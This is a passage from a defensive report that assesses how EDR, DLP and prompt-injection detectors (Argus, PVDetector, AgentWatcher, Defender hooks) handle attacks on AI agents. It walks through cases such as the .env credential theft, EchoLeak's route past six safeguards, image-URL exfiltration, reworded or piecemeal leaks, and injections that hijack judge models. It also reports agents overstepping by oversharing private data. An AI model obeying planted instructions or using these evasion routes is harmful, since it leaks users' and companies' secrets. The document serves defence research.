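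#### From containers to company laptops

The tests in ACE differ from EDR on a programmer's laptop. Each container held one agent session, so the researchers knew which system calls belonged to it. They did not test agents built into code editors or desktop applications, which share the machine with the user's other activity. They also scored each session after it had ended, when the secrets would already have leaked. They did not test a commercial EDR product, so the trained detectors show what system calls can reveal, not what existing products detect.

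The mix of attacks also matters. Altered MCP servers account for 1,979 of the 4,047 sessions, and in some of the others the user asked for the harmful action directly. In the scenario closest to the .env attack, a web page told the agent to send data to an attacker's address, but the agent declined every time, so the scenario produced no malicious sessions. The closest successful attacks put the instruction in a file and targeted credentials. The table lists them under direct reading of credentials, where system calls and application records scored almost the same.

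### Adding the user's request

If a monitor needs to know what the user wanted, it could compare the agent's system calls with the user's request. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents Argus, a Linux system that does this. For instance, before an agent sends data to an outside address, Argus checks whether the user's request or company policy allows it. If fixed rules don't settle the question, Argus uses a separate language model.

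Kashyap and colleagues tested Argus with four models and 15 scenarios for most types of attack. They ran each scenario five times and counted the attack as successful if any run worked. With every model, attacks failed in at least 73.3% of scenarios involving credential theft, command execution or instructions planted in software build logs. These attacks often start an unexpected program or contact an unexpected address.

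Results were much worse for attacks placed in ordinary files, search results and web pages. With GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.2, only 20% to 46.7% of those attacks failed. All of them failed with Claude Opus 4.7, but that model refused nearly all injected instructions even without Argus. The percentages include attacks that the model itself refused, so they overstate what the monitoring adds.

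According to Kashyap and colleagues, the results are weaker because reading files, searching and requesting web pages are all common in legitimate tasks. The system calls therefore give little indication of whether the user wanted these actions. Argus also can't guarantee protection when an attack stays within the actions that the task allows. For example, if the user asks the agent to edit a file, an injection can make it write something false there without any additional permission.

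### Whether EDR is "blind" to agents

Several companies describe EDR as blind to agents, and most of them sell something meant to fix this. Palo Alto Networks' *Your EDR is Blind to the Agentic Frontier* (2026) promotes a product category called Agentic Endpoint Security and gives no detection results. Backslash Security's *Take back control of your AI agents* calls EDR blind to what happens between the operating system and the model, and includes a table comparing EDR with Backslash's own product.

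Endpoint tools can detect some of what agents do, so it is wrong to call them "blind" to agents' actions. Sophos's software blocked agents that were decrypting browser data and changing startup settings, and Elastic's rules detected the tunnel and the attempt to make it permanent. In ACE, trained detectors using only system calls did clearly better than chance, even on unfamiliar attacks. Li and colleagues' claim that the lack of context makes it "impossible" to distinguish malicious from harmless agent behaviour is also too strong if it applies to every attack.

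But the companies are right that traditional EDR misses the text, which an analyst often needs to interpret the actions. In *Rethinking Security*, Darley, a co-founder of the agent security company Geordie, makes the argument more carefully. Darley says that prompt injection happens well above the level of processes and that EDR needs reinforcement rather than replacement. Darley also points out that many agents act through cloud services. The EDR on a user's laptop can fairly be called "blind" to an agent that runs entirely in the cloud.

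EDR makers have started to add the missing information. In September, CrowdStrike (2026) introduced Falcon Guardian and described the endpoint as the control point for agent security. On its product page, CrowdStrike acknowledges that traditional endpoint security covers only activity on the device. Microsoft's agent hooks have a similar purpose. Without them, according to *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint*, Defender can still observe an agent's later behaviour, but with less context.

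These additions depend on the agent as well as the EDR product. CrowdStrike says Falcon Guardian connects prompts and tool calls to later activity on the device for "supported agents". Canale and Soulis note that a working agent can be a few dozen lines of Python with no installer or product name. If an employee writes one, the EDR software will probably be able to monitor only the agent's processes, files and connections.

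## Data loss prevention: recognising sensitive data as it leaves

EDR can record that a coding agent opened .env and then contacted an unfamiliar address, but it usually doesn't record what the agent sent. DLP inspects the data being sent.

Companies mostly bought DLP to catch employees' mistakes, such as emailing a customer list to the wrong person. Microsoft's *Data loss prevention overview*, an older training page, says DLP is meant to prevent accidental sharing and acknowledges that a determined user will find another way to share the data. Texas A&M University's *Data Loss Prevention*, a guide to the same product, says it is also meant to prevent intentional theft. Prompt injection resembles both accidents and theft, because the employee means no harm but the attacker may be able to choose how the data leaves and what form it takes.

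### How DLP recognises sensitive data

The most common method is pattern matching. A US Social Security number, for example, has nine digits in groups of three, two and four. Microsoft's DLP product, Purview, combines such patterns with keywords, functions that check whether a match is valid, and supporting evidence near the match.

Exact data matching looks for specific values from the company's own records, such as customer account numbers. The software stores a hash of each account number the company supplies, then hashes the numbers it finds in outgoing text and checks for matches. This causes few false alarms because an unrelated number is unlikely to match one of the company's.

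Document fingerprinting suits standard documents such as contracts and application forms. The software records the wording that all copies share and flags any file that contains enough of it. Trained classifiers learn from examples to recognise types of document such as CVs and source code. They need no fixed format or wording, but they make more mistakes.

With sensitivity labels, DLP software does not need to recognise the content of a file. A person or a program marks the file as "confidential", and the software only has to read the mark. This works well, but only for files that have the right label.

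### One card number, written two ways

Suppose an email contains the card number 4111 1111 1111 1111 and an expiry date. According to Microsoft's *Credit card number*, Purview looks for 14 to 19 digits and then applies the Luhn test, a checksum that card issuers build into their numbers. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts nine from any result above nine, and checks that all the digits add up to a multiple of ten.

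In this number, the doubled digits are the 4 and seven of the 1s, which give 8 + 14 = 22. The other eight 1s give 8, so the total is 30 and the number passes. Changing any one digit would make it fail.

About one random number in ten also passes, so the checksum alone would cause many false matches at a company with 16-digit order numbers. For high confidence, Purview also requires an expiry date or a keyword such as "card number" within 300 characters. The email has an expiry date, so it meets this condition too. (Purview would actually ignore this number, because card companies reserve it for testing, but it would catch a real card number in the same way.)

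Suppose the email instead describes the card number as "a four followed by fifteen ones". The recipient can still work out the number, but the text contains no digits for the pattern to match or the checksum to test. Exact data matching fails for the same reason. A trained classifier might recognise that the email discusses payment details, but it might also flag a harmless email about a bill.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A stolen password is useful only if every character can be recovered, so the attacker can encode it but not paraphrase it. News of a planned takeover has no fixed pattern and is just as valuable when reworded.

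A label can survive rewording if software copies it from the source to the new text. Kusenberg (2026), in *Copilot Created the Document*, tested this with Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Since July 2026, files that Copilot generates have inherited the highest label in the data it used. Kusenberg asked it to turn a "Highly Confidential" conversation about an invented acquisition into a Word report, and the report received the same label. But this feature applies to files, so if an agent puts the same facts into a web request, there is no file to carry the label.

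### Where DLP looks

A DLP product can only check the channels it covers. Microsoft says its product covers email, shared files, Teams messages, Office applications, Windows and Mac devices, and some outside cloud services. It says the product monitors actions on devices such as copying a file to a USB stick or network share, printing it, and opening it in an unapproved application or browser.

When Purview finds a match, it can warn the user, block the transfer, or block it unless the user gives a reason for overriding the policy. The override is designed for a person who knows why they are sending the data. If an agent is sending it, the user may not know a transfer is happening, and may approve it to let the agent finish.

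To stop the .env attack, DLP would have to inspect the agent's connection and recognise the secrets inside it. A browser check won't help if the agent uses a command-line program. A network check can cover that program, but it has to decrypt the traffic first. Some cloud companies' access keys start with a fixed prefix, which makes them easy to match. A database password that a programmer made up has no set format, so the company using DLP would have to add it to an exact-match table.

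An endpoint policy could act earlier by preventing the agent from opening files that DLP classifies as sensitive, but it would also block legitimate reads, as an EDR rule that protects .env does.

### Attacks that leave no data to find

DLP looks for sensitive data leaving the company, so it misses injections that cause only other kinds of harm. An agent tricked into deleting a project's files sends nothing out. In the CV example, the recruiter's model produces a normal-looking recommendation, and no confidential information leaves the company.

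A DLP rule may well recognise the account number in a fraudulent payment request, but legitimate requests contain account numbers too, and the rule cannot tell which recipient the company meant to pay. Blocking every request that contains an account number would also stop legitimate payments.

### How many leaks matching misses

Even when data does leave, matching can miss it. Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, measured this for credentials, using attacks designed to make a language model reveal secrets from its context window. They compared detectors on a 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen-2.5:

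| Method | AUROC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for the exact text | 0.73 | 8% |
| Fuzzy matching, which allows small differences | 0.80 | 11% |
| Embedding similarity | 0.90 | 9% |
| Reading the model's internal state | 0.998 | 1.5% |

Embedding similarity converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how close two lists are, so it can catch some reworded leaks. But its false positive rate of 9% is too high for a busy agent.

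The method that reads the model's internal state did much better and can raise an alarm before the model writes anything. However, it needs access to the model's internals, and the researchers in this experiment knew where the credentials were. Chauhan and Revankar describe the figures as controlled laboratory results that do not guarantee performance in real use.

They also tested slow leaks, in which the model reveals a secret in pieces over a long conversation. They wrote 50 conversations of 20 turns each, in which four to eight turns leaked something. Searching for the exact text of the secret caught none of them, because no single reply contained all of it. A monitor that added up the estimated leakage across turns caught 90% without blocking any harmless conversations. The conversations it missed leaked early and ended before the total reached the threshold. The test was small and used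 invented conversations, but it illustrates a weakness in checking each message separately.

A company can also plant honeytokens, fake credentials that nobody should ever use, to give DLP exact values to search for. If a model's context contains *m* real credentials and *k* fake ones, and the attacker takes one at random, the chance of taking a fake is *k*/(*m* + *k*). With one real key and three fakes, that is 75%. The .env attack takes the whole file, so it would include any fakes planted there. But an agent that legitimately sends the file to its model provider would send the fakes too, so the company would need to allow that destination or accept some false alarms.

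A plain text search for planted credentials caught 30% of the single-message attacks in the same study, with no false positives. The researchers studied attacks that leak secrets through the model's written replies. They did not test secrets sent inside tool calls, as in the .env attack, and they call this a severe blind spot. They recommend running the same checks on a tool call before the software carries it out.

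#### Copied and reworded leaks

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, looked at leaks of other kinds of private data. They attacked agents that had access to stored memories, documents or tool results. Human labellers then reviewed 200 of the outputs and found that 100 had leaked something useful to an attacker. Exact matching caught 88 of these and missed the 12 in which the model had reworded or shortened the private content.

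A real DLP product would probably miss more than 12%. Huang and colleagues knew which records each agent had retrieved and could search for them directly. Their attacks also asked the agents to reproduce private content, which makes exact copies more likely.

Agents that overshare while doing ordinary work are harder to catch by matching. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested several detection methods on 1,000 passages from agents working with medical, financial, legal and corporate records. Searching for unique markers planted in the data caught 8% of leaks. Adding patterns for structured data, such as Social Security numbers and card numbers that pass the Luhn test, raised this to 18%. When a language model also judged each passage's meaning, the combined system caught 93% of leaks but wrongly flagged 4.8% of harmless passages.

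The patterns missed so much because the models usually described the data in their own words, such as writing that a patient was being treated for diabetes instead of giving the diagnostic code. The 18% figure is the closest to conventional DLP, although a company could improve on it with exact-match tables and labels. It also applies mainly to facts. Passwords and access keys are more likely to leave as exact copies, so matching should work better for them.

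### Leaks between agents

When several agents share a task, the messages between them may contain more private information than the final answer. El Yagoubi and colleagues ran 1,000 scenarios on five models, with one agent coordinating the work and another carrying out part of it. Each scenario typically included 29 private fields, of which only about three were necessary for the task. They counted a leak whenever an unnecessary field appeared.

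When several agents shared the task, the final answer leaked sensitive data in 27.2% of runs, compared with 43.2% when a single agent did the whole task. But messages between the agents leaked data in 68.8% of runs. In 41.7% of runs, the data leaked only internally, so an auditor who checked only the final answer would have missed the leak.

This definition counts some leaks in which no outsider receives the data, such as when one agent sends a patient's full record to another agent inside the same hospital. The results also provide little evidence about prompt injection, because the messages between agents leaked in 69.3% of runs with no attack and 66.3% of runs with the strongest attacks. The leaks seem to have happened mainly because the models tended to pass on everything they had. The models tested were older, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may be more selective.

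Internal sharing still makes theft easier, because an attacker who hijacks one agent can get data that the agent never needed. In a smaller test of 100 scenarios per model, agents also put unnecessary sensitive data into requests to external tools in 62% to 86% of cases, depending on the model.

Checking the final answer does not reduce internal leaks. In another test by El Yagoubi and colleagues, an output filter cut leaks in the final answer from 48% to 1%, but internal leaks stayed at 31%. They then built a filter for messages between agents and for the agents' shared memory, which reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4% in 120 scenarios. The share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. That is a fairly small drop, but the filter had a list of the fields each task required. A company would have to write such a list for its own tasks, and agents are often useful because nobody has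 planned the task in that much detail.

### EchoLeak, control by control

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker steal a company's data by sending an employee an email. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything. Researchers at Aim Security reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack.

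*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces how the attack got past each safeguard. The malicious email stayed in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved it along with internal files. The injected instructions made Copilot put confidential information into the web address of an image in its answer. When the employee's application tried to load the image, it sent out the address with the confidential information in it.

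| Stage | Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | Spam and malware filters | It was plain text with no malware |
| Microsoft screens the email | Injection classifier | The instructions resembled ordinary business correspondence |
| Copilot gathers material | Separation of outside and internal content | Copilot put the email in the same context as internal files |
| Copilot writes its answer | Filter that removes outside links | The filter did not recognise one link format |
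| The application displays the answer | Need for the user to click | The application loaded images automatically |
| The application requests the image | List of approved domains | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch outside addresses |

The injected instructions also kept Copilot from mentioning the email in its answer, so the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image.

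Reddy and Gujral did not test DLP products, but DLP in the mail system would have found little in the attack they describe. The incoming email contained instructions and no sensitive data, and the stolen data did not leave by email.

DLP on the employee's device would have had a slightly better chance of catching the leak. Copilot read the files on Microsoft's servers, so nobody copied, printed or uploaded a file on the device. The device received an answer that the employee had permission to see, and the application then requested an image. A DLP product that checks only file activity would have missed this, but one that also inspected the addresses of web requests could have found the data.

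The same request crossed the company's network, where a DLP product could have read the full address if it decrypted the traffic. It might have blocked a card number in the usual format, but it would probably have missed a sentence about an unannounced project. The request went to a Microsoft domain, and companies sometimes exempt Microsoft's services from decryption because they trust them and want them to run quickly. The Teams service then passed the data to the attacker from Microsoft's servers, where the company's tools could not inspect the connection.

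DLP on the device or network could therefore have caught the theft at only one point, and only if it covered that point and the data was recognisable. When an agent runs entirely in the provider's cloud, there may be no such point. In ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's research agent, the data left directly from OpenAI's servers.

Microsoft's fix did not end this type of attack. In June 2026, *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reported a flaw that could have allowed data theft after a single click. In December, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more attacks on Copilot that needed no click. Simonovich published the work for Cato Networks, which sells AI security products.

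*Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) describes attacks that sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code. Microsoft had fixed all three by 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks that used them. These different routes are a problem for DLP because a rule that checks image addresses won't catch data sent through a link to a saved file.

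### Inspecting prompts sent to AI services

DLP makers have added checks for data that employees send to AI services. Microsoft's Purview can inspect text going to ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, either in the Edge browser or on the network, though Microsoft describes these features as previews. For its own Copilot, Microsoft offers two policies for prompts that contain sensitive data such as passport numbers. One stops Copilot from answering, and the other lets it answer from internal sources but blocks web searches, so that the data doesn't go to an outside search provider.

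These checks are useful against careless pasting, but an injection is often outside the user's prompt. In EchoLeak, the employee's question could have been harmless, because Copilot itself found the confidential files. The Copilot policies check only the text that the user types, not files uploaded with it, which may contain sensitive data or an injection.

Inspecting an agent's traffic to its model provider could help more, because in the .env attack the secrets go to the model before they go to the attacker. A network DLP product that could decrypt this traffic and recognise the secrets could block them before they reached the model, so the model could not put them into a tool call. A hijacked agent might still run a command that sends the file directly, without showing the model its contents.

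This would also stop the agent from using .env to solve a genuine login problem. Some companies may be happy with that, since they do not want their passwords on a model provider's servers. Others would have to give programmers another way to solve such problems.

### Keeping labelled content away from the assistant

DLP can also prevent an assistant from reading sensitive content. With Purview, a company can stop Copilot from processing files or emails that have a particular sensitivity label. This is a promising defence against prompt injection because it does not depend on recognising the attack or the stolen data. An injection can't make Copilot reveal the contents of a document it never reads, even in paraphrase.

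A sensitivity label alone does not stop an AI tool from using a file. Bertram (2026) warns in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP* that a file can be labelled "Highly Confidential" without any rule that makes Copilot act on the label. Labels also have limited effect on other companies' AI tools. In a discussion on an event page by Emily_Perina, a Microsoft employee explained that a label won't stop someone from uploading a file to ChatGPT. If the label also encrypts the file, ChatGPT can't read it, and a separate endpoint policy can block the upload.

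Even the right rule lets some information through. Microsoft says a blocked document can still appear in Copilot's citations, where its title may reveal something sensitive. The policy covers emails sent since the start of 2025 but not calendar invitations. It originally covered only files in Microsoft's cloud storage. Itelio's copy of a Microsoft notice, *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, describes an extension to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in all locations, with the rollout starting in April 2026.

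Unlabelled files are a bigger gap, since companies rarely label everything. Microsoft plans a policy that would keep sensitive but unlabelled files and emails out of answers from Cowork, another of its AI products. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives an estimated date of January 2027. The policy will depend on how the files were classified earlier, so it may miss the same kinds of content that DLP misses elsewhere.

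The other option is to keep the attacker's text out. Since August 2026, administrators have been able to stop Copilot from using external or untrusted emails as source material (Asböck, 2026, *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*). This would have blocked EchoLeak when Copilot retrieved the email. The feature is in preview and off by default, perhaps because many people want Copilot to summarise emails from customers and suppliers. It would not stop an injection in a web page or in an outside document that a colleague had saved.

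None of these Copilot policies would help against the .env attack, because the agent is a different product and a .env file normally has no sensitivity label.

#### The Copilot fault of January 2026

Blocking by label works only if the software follows the policy. In January 2026, customers noticed that Copilot Chat was summarising emails marked as confidential, even though their companies had set a DLP policy to prevent it. The cause was a software error, which Microsoft tracked as CW1226324, and no prompt injection or attacker was involved.

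Customers first reported the fault on 21 January, and Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February, according to Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). In its advisory of 3 February, Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that affected emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Emails in other folders did not seem to be affected, although TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* points out that a sent email often includes the earlier messages it replies to.

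Copilot works with the permissions of the person using it, so the fault did not by itself give employees access to other people's mailboxes. But it removed a protection, so a prompt injection that hijacked Copilot during those weeks could have used confidential emails from the two folders, even at a company that had labelled everything correctly.

Companies can test for this kind of fault. After the fix, Office365ITPros sent a confidential email about an invented project and asked Copilot Chat to find information about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the contents. The policy worked, but the reply still revealed that an email about the project existed.

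## Detectors that read prompts and tool responses

Injection detectors examine the text an agent reads, which antivirus, EDR and DLP mostly do not. A company can run one on the user's prompt, on a tool response before it reaches the model, or on a tool call together with the text that led to it. The detector returns a score or a yes-or-no answer, and the software around it blocks the text, stops the agent or raises an alert.

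### Trained classifiers

Many detectors are small language models trained on harmless prompts and known injections. Examples are PIGuard, Meta's Prompt Guard and Protect AI's detector. Unlike a list of blocked phrases, these models can recognise injections whose exact wording was not in their training data. They are also fast. *PVDetector* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) timed Prompt Guard 2 and the Protect AI detector at about 0.05 seconds per query.

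Classifiers do worse on attacks that differ from their training examples. In the same tests, Prompt Guard 2 caught every attack that used one method but missed 98.7% when the same requests were presented using another. The classifier that let the EchoLeak email through had a similar problem, because the email resembled ordinary business correspondence.

Detectors can also miss injections in long documents. In *AgentWatcher*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026) put injections into long government reports and asked a model to summarise them. The simpler of their two attacks succeeded 86% of the time with no detector, 86% with Prompt Guard and 80% with PIGuard. A documentation page can also be long, with the injection taking up only a line or two.

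### A second language model as judge

A company can instead ask a general-purpose language model whether the text contains an injection. The model needs no special training and can explain its answer, but it may flag far too much harmless text.

*Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents* (Song, Dai and Tao, 2026) tests this on the descriptions that tell an agent what each tool does. Of the 503 descriptions collected, 377 contained an injection. The open model Qwen3-8B flagged all 377, but it also flagged 115 of the 126 harmless ones. Its accuracy was 77.1%, only slightly above the 75% it would have scored by flagging everything. PromptArmor, another system that uses a language model as judge, flagged only 1.6% of the harmless descriptions but missed 60.7% of the injected ones. A harmless tool description is itself a set of instructions to a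 model, so a judge that reads only the description has little evidence to distinguish it from an injected one.

Song and colleagues therefore had the judge compare the description with the tool's code. A model first summarises what the code does, without relying on the description, and then checks whether the description asks for anything the code does not do. With Qwen3-14B, this method missed 3.5% of the injected descriptions and flagged 12.7% of the harmless ones. Most of the false alarms came from simplified test tools whose code did less than described.

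A false positive rate of 12.7% is tolerable here because the check runs once per tool, and again only when the tool changes. A company that vetted 200 harmless tools would have about 25 false alarms to review. But the method needs the tool's source code, which the operator of a remote MCP server may not share. It also depends heavily on the model used as the judge, and it missed 98.1% of the injections when the judge was the older Vicuna-7B.

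The judge is a language model reading hostile text, so an injection can affect it too. In two of the tests by Song and colleagues, the injected text partly hijacked the judge, which then failed to return a usable answer. Software can treat a missing answer as an alarm. A hijacked judge that answers "harmless" is a worse problem, because its answer looks the same as a correct one.

### PVDetector: checking a request against the agent's purpose

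Some agents have a narrow job. A recipe assistant, for example, should answer questions about cooking and refuse everything else, so a detector can look for requests outside that purpose without relying on known attack patterns.

PVDetector does this by reading the model's internal state. Wang, Xiao and colleagues noticed that a model tricked into answering a forbidden question sometimes remarked that the question was outside its role. They suspected that the model's internal state still registered the conflict even when the model complied, and they built a detector to measure it:

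1. Write 30 pairs of queries. One query in each pair breaks the agent's rules and the other is allowed.
2. Run them through the model and record its internal state, a long list of numbers, at each layer.
3. At each layer, subtract the average state for allowed queries from the average for forbidden ones. The result is a direction, **v**, that points from "allowed" towards "forbidden".
4. For a new query with internal state **h**, calculate how far it lies along that direction: *s* = (**h** · **v**) / ‖**v**‖.
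5. Combine the scores from the layers that best separate the two groups, and flag the query if the total is above a threshold.

Suppose the internal state had only two numbers. If forbidden queries average (4, 1) and allowed ones average (1, 1), then **v** is (3, 0). A new query at (3, 5) scores 3 and one at (1, 6) scores 1, so the first looks more like a violation. The second number has no effect because its average is the same in both groups. Real models use thousands of numbers per layer, but the calculation is the same.

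PVDetector can be built without examples of attacks, which should help it detect new ones. Wang, Xiao and colleagues tested the recipe assistant on three open models, using five kinds of attack. The detector missed at most 0.33% of the attacks of each kind. Its false positive rate was 0.34%, 0.85% or 2.68%, depending on the model, although the researchers had set each threshold to keep the rate at or below 1% on a separate sample. The false positive rate was 3.67% for a simulated factory agent that could read data but not change it. Each check took about 0.11 seconds.

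These results are very good, but the test was fairly easy. A language model wrote the harmless queries, and the researchers kept only those that the agent accepted. They built the attacks only from requests that the agent normally refused, so the two groups were already well separated. The detector also has to fit the agent. When the researchers used the direction from a trip-planning assistant on the recipe assistant, PVDetector missed 26.7% of one kind of attack on Llama 3.1.

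The attacker in these tests is the user, so they give little evidence about indirect prompt injection. In the .env attack, the programmer's question is harmless and the injection arrives in a tool response. A coding agent's purpose is also much broader than a recipe assistant's, and reading .env can fall within it. Because PVDetector also needs access to the model's internal state, it suits a company that runs its own model for a narrow job.

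### AgentWatcher: tracing an action back to its cause

Like *ActGuard*, *AgentWatcher* starts from the action the agent is about to take and looks for the text that led to it. It then has a judge assess only that text. This should work better against the .env attack, because the suspicious request to read .env traces back to a line in the documentation page.

The first step uses attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it processes a later one. AgentWatcher feeds the user's task, the outside text and the proposed action into an open model, Llama-3.1-8B in the main tests. For each token in the outside text, it calculates *a*, the average attention that the tokens of the action pay to it. It then slides a window of ten tokens along the text and averages the values inside:

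*S*(*i*) = (*a*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ₊₁ + … + *a*ᵢ₊₉) / 10

AgentWatcher takes the highest-scoring window and adds the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it. It repeats this to get three passages that don't overlap, so the judge reads at most 630 tokens, however long the page is. Choosing passages this way avoids cutting an injection in half, which can happen when software divides a document into fixed blocks. The model that calculates attention doesn't have to be the one that runs the agent, so AgentWatcher can protect agents that use closed models.

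In the second step, a small language model checks the passages against written rules. Under one rule, any request for something beyond the user's task is an injection. Another exempts instructions the agent needs to follow to complete the task, such as installation steps in documentation. A company can change the rules to suit its work.

#### Results

Wang, Zou and colleagues tested AgentWatcher on 200 cases from AgentDojo, using GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, and on WASP, a set of web-browsing tasks that used GPT-4o:

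| Detector | AgentDojo: tasks completed without attacks | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | WASP: correct actions without attacks | WASP: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 22% | 99% | 31% |
| Prompt Guard | 40% | 13% | 99% | 26% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 6–8% | 8% | 13% |
| AgentWatcher | 71% | 0–1% | 99% | 2% |

GPT-4o-mini ignored most of the injections even without a detector, so the 1% attack success rate with AgentWatcher does not mean that AgentWatcher detected 99% of them. Wang, Zou and colleagues don't report a false positive rate. The drop in completed tasks from 73% to 71% suggests few harmful false alarms on AgentDojo, but it doesn't reflect false alarms on tasks that the agent would have failed anyway.

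The effect of PIGuard's false alarms varied widely between tests. In this study, PIGuard lowered the agent's performance on AgentDojo by two percentage points but made the WASP agent almost useless. In Liu's test, also on AgentDojo, its false alarms would have stopped most tasks. The two studies probably set up or applied the detector differently, so a company should measure false alarms on its own agents.

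Most of AgentWatcher's advantage on AgentDojo seems to come from the judge and its rules rather than from tracing the action. The AgentDojo results barely changed when the judge received all the outside text instead of only the passages selected by tracing. Tracing helped more on a code-completion test with long inputs, where it cut the success rate of simple attacks from 10% to 3%.

#### Ambiguous instructions

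The researchers also tested AgentWatcher on AgentDyn, a newer set of shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks. No attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 48.3% of the tasks when there were no attacks. In one false alarm, the user had asked for a pencil set, and AgentWatcher flagged an unrelated email in the agent's inbox as an injection. The email was from someone called Alice, who asked the user to buy a light bulb through her account and gave the password.

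The agent was checking a one-time code needed to pay for the pencils, not buying a light bulb, and the judge's explanation described this step as necessary. But the judge's instructions require it to report any injection in the passages, even if the agent is acting correctly. AgentWatcher therefore uses the action to choose which text to read, but judges the text rather than the action.

Alice's email may well be a genuine favour between friends, and reading it carefully cannot settle that. A rule about which sources to trust can help. One of AgentWatcher's rules treats instructions as harmless if they come from a source that the user named, which avoids false alarms when the user asks the agent to act on a particular email. But the rule could also let through the hidden text in the .env attack, if the programmer had told the agent to consult that documentation site. A narrower rule that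 trusted the site for advice about the software, but not for requests to read secrets, would be safer.

#### Time per check

Each AgentWatcher check takes about 8.2 seconds on an A100, a powerful data-centre processor, so checking every call in a task with 20 tool calls would add nearly three minutes. Wang, Zou and colleagues suggest checking only risky actions, such as running shell commands or opening credentials, and skipping ordinary file reads. A company would then have to list .env among its credentials, or reads of that file would go unchecked.

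### Detectors in endpoint products

On a laptop, a detector can receive text through agent hooks, which Microsoft uses for runtime protection in Defender for Endpoint. At each hook, the agent pauses and passes its data to Defender, which scans it for prompt injection before the agent continues. Microsoft describes these as quick checks at fixed points, not continuous monitoring of the agent's process.

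Defender checks prompts, tool calls and tool responses. In block mode, it stops the action, notifies the user and alerts the company's security team. In audit mode, it alerts the team but lets the action continue. Microsoft recommends starting in audit mode to find out how accurate the detections are, which is sensible given the lack of published measurements. Microsoft's guide to the feature doesn't specify what kind of detector Defender uses.

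*Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint* shows how this works on one Windows machine. Defender had added a policy to GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line coding agent. The policy ran a Defender program at five hooks, which were the three main checks plus the start and end of the agent's work. Each run had a limit of 12 seconds. A company should find out whether the agent stops or carries on when a check exceeds the limit, because if it carries on, the detector gives no protection at that moment. The guide did not trigger a block, so it confirms that the hooks ran but not that they catch attacks.

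#### Which agents Defender supports

Microsoft announced the feature on 2 June 2026. *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026) lists Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI as the first supported agents, with OpenClaw and OpenAI's Codex "coming soon". Defender could already discover more than 20 kinds of agent on Windows and Mac computers, so an agent may appear in a company's inventory even if Defender doesn't inspect its prompts. Miller (2026) called the protected range "narrow but important" in *Find and Secure Local AI Tools with Defender for Endpoint*, an analyst report from later that month.

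A later hands-on guide by Appel lists an expanded set of six products that Defender inspects through hooks: Claude Code, Claude Desktop in its coding mode, GitHub Copilot CLI, the GitHub Copilot app, and the Claude and Copilot extensions for the code editor VS Code. The feature was still in public preview and available only on devices that receive beta updates. Appel advised using it on a few test machines.

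Appel also shows the feature blocking Microsoft's own demonstration prompt. A company can use this test to confirm that the feature is switched on, but can learn little from it about real injections. One reader commented that the same prompt raised no alert on their machine, even with everything enabled.

Microsoft also has a preview feature that isolates emails containing malicious AI instructions before delivery. That would be the right point to stop an attack like EchoLeak, if the detector can recognise an instruction written as business correspondence.

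### The .env attack at each inspection point

A coding agent with hooks gives Defender six chances to inspect the .env attack:

| What happens | Inspection point | What a detector could find |
|---|---|---|
| The programmer asks a question | User prompt | Nothing, because the question is harmless |
| The agent asks to fetch the documentation | Tool call | Nothing unusual |
| The page comes back | Tool response | The hidden instruction |
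| The agent asks to read .env | Tool call | A request that the question doesn't explain |
| The contents come back | Tool response | Secrets, but no instruction |
| The agent asks to send them out | Tool call | An unfamiliar address and the secrets |

A detector has the best chance of stopping the attack when the page returns, before the model reads the hidden instruction. In Microsoft's example, Defender detects the injection at this point and blocks the action before any data leaves. In audit mode, Defender would alert the security team, but the secrets would still leave.

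If the detector misses the hidden text, the attack is harder to detect at later checks. The request to read .env contains no injected wording, so a detector has to compare it with the programmer's question. Defender receives both, but Microsoft doesn't say whether it compares them. The contents of .env contain nothing an injection detector would recognise, although a DLP check at the same hook could recognise the secrets. The final tool call is the last chance to detect the attack, and the address may be the only clear sign of it.

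A hook also shows only what passes between the agent and its tools. In the 0DIN demonstration, the agent ran a setup command that fetched malicious instructions and executed them directly. The tool call would have contained only the ordinary-looking command, and the malicious instructions never had to pass through the model. EDR has a better chance of detecting this attack because it records the programs that the command starts.

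#### Agents without hooks

Defender can inspect some agents without hooks by reading the traffic between the agent and its model provider. Appel says this network inspection covers OpenClaw, Ollama Desktop and two versions of ChatGPT's desktop app. CrowdStrike's *Network Inspection* documents a comparable feature for Windows 11.

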